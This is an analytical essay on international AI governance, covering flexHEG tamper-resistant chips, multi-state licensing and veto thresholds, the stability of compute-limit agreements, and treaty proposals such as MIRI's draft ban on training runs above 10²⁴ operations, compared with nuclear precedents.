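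The proposal addresses a problem familiar from arms control. Two rival states might both accept limits on AI if each could check that the other was complying. But a thorough inspection would probably expose military and commercial secrets, and no third party exists that both states would trust with them. A flexHEG device would serve as that third party.

David Dalrymple, the co-author who had the original idea, wanted chips to enforce the rules by themselves, without reporting to anyone, and to reject any later rule that required them to report. He and his co-authors concluded that early versions could not do this. A chip that searches a program for security flaws does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so someone outside the chip has to judge which it is. Governments would therefore keep much of the discretion Dalrymple hoped to remove.

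### Inside the enclosure

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with its memory and a small second computer, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt data for a chosen recipient and sign statements about what the chip has done. If sensors detected drilling or probing, the device would erase its secret keys. It could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

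Suppose two states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its chip's results, listing how many operations every contributing chip has performed. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 and sends it back, a single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. The receipt lists A and B separately, so the total is correctly 3,000. After training, the processors can combine their receipts into one statement that the model stayed under the limit, without revealing the model's design or the exact count.

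A developer could try to cheat by stopping at the limit, saving the half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that chips should accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has checked the data or it is at least a few months old. With a three-month wait after each run, reaching 10²⁷ operations in ten runs would take more than two years.

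Each state must also believe that its rival has not hidden a flaw in the device. Two blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. This stops either bloc from exploiting a secret weakness in its own processor, but it creates a new veto, because a bloc could halt chips by making its processor produce wrong outputs. Petrie and Aarne note the risk of sabotage and suggest using three processors, so that two matching outputs can override the third.

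Inspectors would also take finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand, a state that slipped in 1,000 rigged devices would have a 63% chance of being caught, and one that slipped in 5,000 would have a 99% chance.

The enclosure is harder to build than the processor because it has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip while keeping probes out. Petrie and Aarne think state-backed attackers could probably defeat the best existing enclosures. They wanted devices in large data centres by 2027, but they estimate that chips with the system built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace others at the frontier after a manufacturer started work. Adding parts to existing machines might take two to four years if it went smoothly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would meanwhile keep running with few guarantees or none.

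### Proofs, common rules and licences

The same device can support three kinds of agreement, which give governments very different powers.

| Use | What the device does | Who gains a power to stop chips |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Proves claims that its owner chooses to make | Nobody |
| Common rules | Refuses work that the shared rules prohibit | Whoever can change the rules or let them expire |
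| Operating licences | Works only while it has a current licence | Whoever can withhold signatures, from a single owner if they wish |

Under a verification agreement, an owner can refuse to prove anything. Other governments would then have to respond by ordinary means, such as ending chip sales or abandoning the limits themselves. Petrie and colleagues argue that verification would therefore give states no coercive power they didn't already have. That seems slightly overstated, because cheap, reliable proof makes it easier to attach conditions to a sale, and a government that controls the supply of chips could demand proof of things unrelated to safety.

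Rules that are the same for every chip are harder to aim at one target, but they could still be unfair. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a controlling group of states could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one rival uses.

Licences let states discriminate openly between chips, which the authors think could be useful. A government might claim that 50,000 chips had gone missing in transit while it ran them in a hidden data centre. Verification can't settle whether the claim is true, because missing chips can't be checked. If the other states could refuse licences for those chips, the government would gain nothing from the false claim.

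Chip owners could also bind themselves to limits without any outside authority needing a key. Two rival developers, for example, might each lock their chips into the same limits for six months. Neither could undo the lock early, and each could check that the other's chips were locked. Both would have to renew before the term ended, so a developer that planned to leave would give the other some warning by not renewing.

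### Five states and an expiring licence

Suppose five states share the power to renew operating licences. If a chip needs the signatures of k states, it stops working when 6 − k of them refuse. The table applies this rule to a case in which two of the five are allied against the other three.

| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop a chip | The two allies | The three allies |
|---|---|---|---|
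| 5 | 1 | Can stop anyone's chips | Can stop anyone's chips |
| 4 | 2 | Can stop anyone's chips | Can stop anyone's chips |
| 3 | 3 | Can't stop their rivals' chips or protect their own | Can stop their rivals' chips and protect their own |
| 2 | 4 | Can protect their own chips | Can protect their own chips |
| 1 | 5 | Can protect their own chips | Can protect their own chips |

If all five states must sign a chip's license, any one of them can shut down a company anywhere in the world and demand concessions for letting it resume. If one signature is enough, a chip can be disabled only when all five refuse to sign, so any state can protect a reckless laboratory on its own territory. When the states are split into alliances of three and two, a simple majority rule gives the larger alliance complete control, though it looks like a fair compromise. Requiring four signatures lets each alliance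 threaten to shut down the other's chips. Requiring only two removes that threat, but also leaves each alliance unable to stop the other's dangerous projects.

Proposals range from requiring every government in a group to sign a licence to requiring only one signature, but they don't always distinguish the effects of these rules. In the first paper, Petrie and colleagues suggest that all or most of the governments might have to sign, "to ensure international accountability". In the third, Aarne and Petrie suggest that one signature should be enough, so that disabling a device requires consensus. Ansari writes that requiring approval by all or a majority could reduce any single party's control over shutdown. A majority rule does reduce it, but if licences expire, a unanimity rule lets any party shut devices down by refusing to sign a renewal.

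A treaty could set different thresholds for different uses. Chips might need one or two signatures for ordinary work and four for a very large training run. A dispute between governments would then be unlikely to stop a hospital from using its chips, while training a new frontier model would need broad consent. This works only if the chip can distinguish the two kinds of work, which is much easier to do by size than by purpose.

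### Who may change the rules

Common rules need updating as AI changes, so whoever approves the updates holds the power. In the simplest arrangement that Aarne and Petrie consider workable, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign each change. Every version of the rules expires after a set time, perhaps three months, but a majority of the group can extend it if they can't all agree on a new one. An appendix to their paper examines this arrangement and several alternatives.

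| Protection | What it prevents | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Every approver must sign a change | Some states imposing rules on another | One state can block an urgent change |
| A supermajority can make changes | One state blocking everything | A coalition can write rules against a minority |
| Rules expire | Owners keeping an old, weaker version | All chips stop if the approvers can't agree |
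| Some approvers can extend the old rules | One state stopping all chips by refusing to sign | Old rules stay in force, with any flaws |
| Some computing is always allowed | A refusal halting all useful work | Nobody can force owners to repair a loophole in this allowance |
| Rules limit future rules | Later governments adding surveillance or favouring a state | Fixed wording may block a rule that turns out to be necessary |
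| Rules can only loosen (a ratchet) | New restrictions of any kind | Nobody can tighten the rules when a new danger appears |

If every approving state must consent to a new restriction, the most permissive government decides. If four states consider a type of training dangerous and the fifth doesn't, that training stays legal. A larger group of approvers protects better against abuse but is more likely to include a permissive state.

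Major powers would probably demand a veto anyway. Under a voting system, a state can protect itself only if it can block a change with its own votes. Blocking a decision that requires k of n votes takes n − k + 1 votes, one more than the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give.

It is hard to decide how many approvers must sign to extend old rules. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. If an extension needs a majority, two of three approvers could threaten to let the rules lapse unless the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and blocks conflicting versions, though they leave the details to later research.

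Guaranteed computing, which continues even if a licence lapses, is the protection that most directly reduces leverage, because it lowers what a target loses by refusing a demand. The guarantee could cover small clusters of chips and particular models that the approvers have permanently declared safe. If a company earned $10 million a day from its chips, $8 million of it from running such models, a lapsed licence would cost it $2 million a day instead of $10 million, and a government could extract correspondingly less. But permanent approval is risky, because people may discover how to misuse a model years later.

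Limits on future rules would be the strongest protection against a later government with worse intentions, and they were central to Dalrymple's original idea. But a chip can't apply a ban on "surveillance" or "favouring one state" until someone translates the ban into a precise test, and that test has to be in a layer of code that nobody can ever correct. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could support such limits.

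A ratchet, which lets the rules loosen but not tighten, is much simpler to build. If owners are free to decline updates, they will install only those that give them more freedom. The first version of the rules would therefore have to be very strict, which states might accept after a serious accident. They could begin by banning all large computing jobs, then permit particular kinds as they learned which were safe.

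### Would states keep to the agreement?

Any of these arrangements is useless if a powerful state would gain by breaking it. Aarne and Petrie test this with a model of two rivals. Staying in the agreement has a value of 1 to each of them. If one breaks it, the other finds out and both race to build the most powerful AI. Winning the race is worth W. Losing is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. The state that breaks the agreement first can expect

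W × (1 − c) × p,

where c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins if it does not. The agreement holds as long as the result is below 1 for both sides.

In the paper's main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If the first state to break the agreement has a 74% chance of winning, then 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.999, which is just below 1, so the agreement holds. The main text rounds the limit up to 75%, which gives 1.0125, so a purely calculating state would cheat. At 75%, the perceived chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 11% for the agreement to hold. The claim that a 10% risk can sustain an agreement is therefore correct, but only just, and it depends on the other two numbers.

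The next table gives the highest chance of winning at which a state would still do better by staying in.

| Value of winning (W) | 5% chance of catastrophe | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

Between equal rivals, whoever moves first should have at least an even chance of winning, so no agreement in the bottom row would survive, however quickly inspectors caught cheats. Much of this result depends on W, the weakest number in the model. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that W could lie between 2 and 10 if governments valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between that range and near-indifference to further gains.

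The 10% has somewhat better support. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie double this because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the average future, and because a war short of extinction would also count. But the model depends on what the two governments believe, so the survey will not restrain a president who thinks the risk is 1%.

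The paper also misstates how likely catastrophe must be to deter cheating whatever the odds of winning. It gives the threshold as 1/W, where W is the value of winning, but the formula gives 1 − 1/W. If W is 3, the threshold is 67%, not 33%.

The paper acknowledges that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3, the limit in the main example would fall from 74% to about 68%. A country that already leads may not want to join. With an 80% chance of winning, it would value the race at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so its rival would have to offer concessions that made the agreement at least 8% more attractive.

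### A state that escapes the rules and blocks the repair

In the scenario that worries Aarne and Petrie most, one of the approving states secretly finds a flaw that unlocks very large numbers of its own chips. The other states discover this and write a repair, but the first state refuses to sign it. The others stay bound by the rules while the first state trains whatever it likes. If the current rules are about to expire and extending them also requires its signature, the other states' chips stop altogether.

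Letting a majority extend the rules removes the threat of a general shutdown but leaves the flaw in place. A lower threshold for repairs would help. Petrie and Aarne's technical design already allows different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update, so four of five states could repair a flaw without the fifth. However, a chip can't reliably tell a repair from a new restriction, so the same four states could write a rule against an innocent fifth and call it a repair, which is the abuse the veto was meant to prevent.

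Even a quick repair might not restore control, because whoever holds chips that no longer enforce the rules can decline to install it. The other states would then want to lift the restrictions on their own chips, which also requires signatures. They could agree in advance on an emergency release, but that would weaken the main advantage of common rules, which is that no state can abandon them overnight.

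In the model, such an escape raises a state's chance of winning. If it raised that chance to 90%, the state would try it unless it believed the risk of catastrophe was above 26%. Aarne and Petrie conclude that many governments might find common rules unacceptable for this reason, and that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. A state that caught its rival cheating could respond at once, because its own chips would not be locked.

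That speed also carries a risk, because every participant in a verification agreement keeps a huge stock of unrestricted chips, and a collapse of the agreement could start an extremely fast race. Common rules would be the better choice if a few hours of forbidden computing could give one state a decisive advantage, because other states could not respond in time. Aarne and Petrie did not find this plausible in 2025. Their preference for verification is convincing as long as such an advantage remains implausible. Verification is also the version that gives governments the least power over one another.

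### Shared control of training runs and model weights

States could also limit their veto to the most dangerous projects. Sastry and colleagues explored a shared start switch for very large training runs, which they thought only extreme circumstances might justify. They suggested that cryptographic proofs could reveal certain facts about a planned run but not its details. FlexHEG devices could enforce such a veto by refusing any run above a certain size unless its licence carried the required signatures.

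Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which rival blocs would each have a veto over the other's computing or its most advanced training runs. They would rarely use it, but it would give the bloc that was behind "leverage to negotiate" for the leader to slow down or share its technology. That leverage is the stated purpose of the veto, whereas in most of the cases so far it was a side effect or an abuse of a safety power. The argument for it is that a nuclear-armed state that sees itself falling hopelessly behind might otherwise attack while it still can.

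The veto would be valuable leverage. A run on 100,000 chips rented at $2.50 an hour each costs $6 million a day, so 60 days of refusal would waste $360 million if the developer had to keep paying for idle chips. The loss could be far larger if the delay made the leading developer lose its lead. A state could demand concessions worth up to that loss, whether or not it doubted the model's safety.

Parties can also share control of the finished model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines shared model governance as an arrangement in which all parties must agree before a model is trained or used. One method is to give each party a different part of the model's weights. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested how well this protects a model from a party that tries to rebuild the missing part. It assumed that the attacker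 had some of the weights, plus either all the training data or a simulator of the task, and measured how much training the attacker needed to recover the original performance.

Recovery was harder for systems that had learned to play video games than for image classifiers, because the attacker had no record of how the trained player behaved. The type of the missing weights and their position in the model mattered more than their number. Five states that each held a fifth of a model might therefore have very unequal protection. Martic and colleagues thought splitting might work where training is very expensive. It would be least reliable against states with plenty of chips, which are the most likely parties to an agreement like this.

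FlexHEG devices also allow what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. The developer encrypts the weights so that only named devices can read them, and those devices will not export the weights or run them without their safeguards. A government could then use a foreign model in complete privacy, and the developer's country could not take it away. Under this arrangement, the foreign hospitals and banks that lost Fable 5 overnight in June 2026 could have kept using it. But nobody could recall a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

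### How much of this exists as a design?

Others have proposed sharing the power to disable chips among several countries, but Ansari objects that they have not designed it in detail. Ansari also found no prototype for shared approval of training runs. Open questions include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, how much delay their approval would add, and what happens when one doesn't respond.

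Ansari's criticism is a little harsh on changes to common rules. The paper by Aarne and Petrie specifies who signs, how long the rules last and how to extend them, and the one by Petrie and Aarne includes a short program that counts valid signatures from different approvers and accepts an update once there are enough. Ansari is right about licences and training runs. Counting signatures is easier than deciding which owner deserves one, and neither paper sets out a procedure for that decision.

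A signatory government may stop responding because it has lost an election, run out of money or gone to war, so a workable system needs a rule for silence. If silence counts as refusal, a government can block a project without giving a reason. Counting silence as consent after 30 days would be fairer, but a chip can't apply that rule alone, because its owner could prevent a refusal from reaching it. Some person or body would have to certify that the government hadn't responded, and would become another key holder.

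## An international off switch: treaty proposals for halting AI development

FlexHEG chips could enforce limits on AI once governments had agreed on those limits. Several researchers have drafted such agreements, and the most ambitious would let governments stop the development of more capable AI everywhere, for decades if necessary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, calls this ability an off switch.

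### Building the switch before anyone wants to use it

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define the off switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for halting dangerous AI development and use on demand. Governments would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, have laws for shutting projects down, and agree on who gives the order. Nobody could set this up during an emergency, so Barnett and Scher want governments to build it first and decide later whether to use it. It could be used for anything from a pause on one kind of training to a worldwide halt.

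Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, expect superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) to cause human extinction if developers build it soon. They compare the off switch with three other futures: light regulation, an American government project to build superintelligence first, and rivals who hold each other back by threatening sabotage. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) again concludes that only an off switch, probably followed by a long halt, avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. People who doubt this could still want an off switch, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists.

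The 2025 strategy leaves open who would control the switch. Barnett and Scher mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible authorities. An American president could act alone, whereas any of the Security Council's five permanent members could block a halt.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI published a much more detailed draft in November 2025.

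### What MIRI's draft would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft treaty articles with commentary. The main limits apply to the number of operations used to train a model. The costs below assume Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2.50 an hour and running at half their top speed, which is optimistic.

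| Operations in a training run | Approximate cost | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Under $7,000 | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | $7,000 to $700,000 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Over $700,000 | Forbidden |

Many universities could afford the smallest training runs that the ban would cover. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the upper limit. People could keep running those models, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train any of them further.

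Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to house the chips at a declared site within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would stay at the sites, at least initially, because remote monitoring isn't reliable enough yet. Ansari likewise found that the hardware mechanisms most needed for verifying a treaty are the least mature. Inspectors could also use simpler methods, such as replacing the fast cables between chips with slow ones. The chips could still answer users' requests, but large-scale training would be impractical.

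Limits on chips would not last without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week. The draft would therefore ban research into more efficient training methods and AI chips, along with teaching or publishing the banned material. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring feasible.

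The draft lets existing models keep running because the models available in August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That assumption now looks weaker. In November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. An agreement signed now would probably also have to control what finished models are used for, which Scher and colleagues accept would be more invasive.

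### A pause button and a chip cartel

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily stop training above a ceiling, for example 10²⁵ operations. Chips would stop after a built-in number of operations or need licences, a registry would track them from factory to user, and governments would cap production. Experts would meet regularly to revise the ceiling, and could lower it whenever a new model matched an older one's test scores with less computation.

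The paper focuses on these mechanisms and treats the diplomatic groundwork as complementary. Control would therefore depend on whom governments chose to set the ceiling and sign the licences.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes regulating AI development rather than halting it. National regulators would examine training runs above about 10²⁶ operations, which might eventually need approval in advance. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries that make advanced chips would refuse to supply large quantities to any country the agency had not found compliant. Belfield argues that stockpiling chips would give a country little protection against being cut off, because chips go out of date within a few years.

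| | MIRI's draft | Compute Pause Button | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips may be | Declared sites, above 16 H100s' worth | Wherever the registry can track them | Large stocks only in compliant countries |
| Who inspects | American, Chinese and international staff | Auditors and regulators | National regulators and the agency |
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Whoever sets the ceiling and signs licences | Chip-making states, using the agency's findings |
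| What happens to violators | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage or attack | Chips stop; seizures and fines | No more advanced chips |
| What happens to non-members | No chip imports, and the same threat of force | Export controls | No large supply of advanced chips |

### A secret training run in Nevada

MIRI's draft treaty gives most decisions to an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. A technical body runs the inspections, but either council member can veto its decisions. Suppose the treaty is in force in 2030, and China reports that the US Army is secretly training a model with 10²⁶ operations at a base in Nevada. The United States replies that the computers there simulate nuclear warheads. It could then veto any decision the technical body made about the base.

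| Possible response | Who can order it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation within five days | Any member state | Nobody, but the answer may be false |
| Pause the run, if inspectors already monitor it | The technical body | The United States or China |
| Inspect the base within 24 hours | Both powers together | The United States or China |
| Find a violation and call for sanctions | Both powers together | The United States or China |
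| Disable the chips remotely, if they have a switch | Both powers together | The United States or China |
| Sabotage or bomb the base | Any member with "credible evidence" | Nobody in advance |

The United States could block every peaceful way of stopping the run. China could then give up or attack, and the draft commits the United States not to treat a measured attack as aggression. It is hard to imagine a president keeping that promise after a strike on an army base. Scher and colleagues openly include the threat of force because they think it makes deterrence work, and it might persuade Washington to let the inspectors in. But Washington would then be responding to the risk of war, and the council's voting rules would have contributed very little.

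Each power would have a much more effective veto over the other's lawful projects. A training run costing $50,000 would need signatures from both countries' inspectors, so China could hold up an American company's translation model and ask for a concession. The technical body could exempt medical and other safe uses, but either power could veto the exemption.

Any member could also raise a false alarm, by mistake or on purpose. Suppose intelligence agencies check 2,000 suspicious American sites a year, two of which break the rules. If the agencies recognise 90% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of innocent sites, they will report about 22 sites, about two of which will be breaking the rules. Inspections are a good way to tell which ones, and the draft allows up to 20 per country each year. But a government could invent a suspicion to get its inspectors inside a rival's military base, so the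 rival would have a legitimate reason to refuse.

A smaller country would have less protection. If the two powers agreed to inspect a laboratory in Brazil, Brazil could object to particular inspectors but not to the inspection. If one of them attacked the laboratory, it would have to announce its purpose, its target and its conditions for stopping, but would not have to publish its evidence. The council would review the attack afterwards by consensus, so the attacker could block a finding against itself.

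Belfield's system would be no better at stopping the Nevada run. Other countries could withhold new chips, but those already installed would keep working, and the United States is one of the main suppliers. Built-in limits like those Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could stop the run without a vote, unless the army had kept older chips or had influence over whoever signs the licences.

### The Baruch Plan and the nuclear inspectors

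In June 1946, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activity. Violators would face swift punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

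The Soviet Union, which had no bomb and expected to lose most votes, wanted existing weapons destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. The commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

MIRI's draft instead keeps the veto, which makes it easier for both great powers to sign but prevents the council from acting against either of them.

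The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a 35-member board on which no country has a veto, but the board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members do. The board found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005, and UN sanctions followed the next year. The agency failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb. In 1993, after receiving intelligence about suspected nuclear sites there, it demanded access, but North Korea refused, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones.

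None of the countries in these cases had a veto. The most likely violators of an AI treaty are the United States and China, which both have one, so the nuclear record probably makes such a treaty look easier to enforce than it would be.

The agency has also had mixed results in dealing with false alarms. In March 2003 it told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The inspectors were right, but the United States and its allies invaded that month anyway.

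Diplomats found one way around the veto in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A participating state could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore only help restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections. An AI treaty could similarly require a suspected site to shut down unless the council voted to keep it open. That would deal with the Nevada run, but would also let either power close the other's data centres with a false report.

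Scher and colleagues mention a similar idea as a way to discourage withdrawal. The two powers could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or build chips that need licences from several countries, as flexHEG devices might. Their draft's withdrawal rules include neither, although the draft would allow remote switches controlled by the full council.

### Who would be left out, and who could cheat

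*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made the case to general readers for halting AI development. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book argues far less fully for two claims its case depends on: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that countries must adopt one now. Scher and colleagues partly fill this gap by arguing that waiting lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities, and that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model.

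The draft would give its founders a lasting advantage. Other members could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but only the council could change the agreement. If the United States and China both wanted to exempt a joint project from the limits, no other member could stop them. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other states could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence.

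Scher and colleagues reply that the two countries lead in AI, that no agreement can work without them, and that a small council can respond faster. This explains why both need a seat, but not why the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose companies are essential to chipmaking, should accept rules they cannot vote on. The commentary suggests that Taiwan could adhere informally, as it does to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and accept inspections without being a member.

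Belfield concedes that a chip agreement could look as unfair as the nuclear treaty, which lets five countries keep weapons it denies to others. He also expects the agreement would probably exclude China, at least from the agency. He answers that China currently faces export controls with no way out, while his agreement would let it earn access by proving compliance. This argument is weaker for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have already negotiated access to chips without an international agency.

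The fear of global tyranny is harder to assess. A treaty that tracks chips and researchers would give governments tools for controlling dissent, and Scher and colleagues suggest that states consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. They answer the concern about tyranny by arguing that without a halt, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That comparison favours a treaty only if superintelligence is fairly near and its makers could control it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful, permanent political order as medium under an off switch, the same as under light regulation. By their estimate, the case for a halt therefore rests on preventing extinction and war rather than preserving freedom.

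Secret projects are a serious problem mainly at the start. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000. A thousand H100s could exceed the treaty's upper limit in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A hidden site of that size would therefore pose little danger unless someone also made forbidden advances in algorithms. The draft relies partly on whistleblowers to reveal such work and would offer them and their families asylum.

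A large undeclared stock of chips would be more dangerous. By the estimate discussed earlier, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. China would have 120 days to find and declare them, and the United States would have no complete sales records to check the list against. Location checks on new chips would not help with those already in China.

### The US and China after Shenzhen

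The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to limit AI development. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

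Scher and colleagues outline a gradual path to their treaty. The two leaders would first issue a joint declaration building on a 2024 understanding about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Their governments would then set up secure communications and exchange confidential information about their data centres before negotiating limits on training. The Shenzhen talks did not complete the first stage, because they produced no detailed joint declaration, but the incident channel is part of the second stage.

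Official attitudes are mixed on both sides. In November Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That month Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Congress is close to banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, which gives Beijing a reason to hide how many chips it has. An incident channel doesn't require either side to reveal its chip count, and it would at least give China a way to ask about Nevada before considering an attack.
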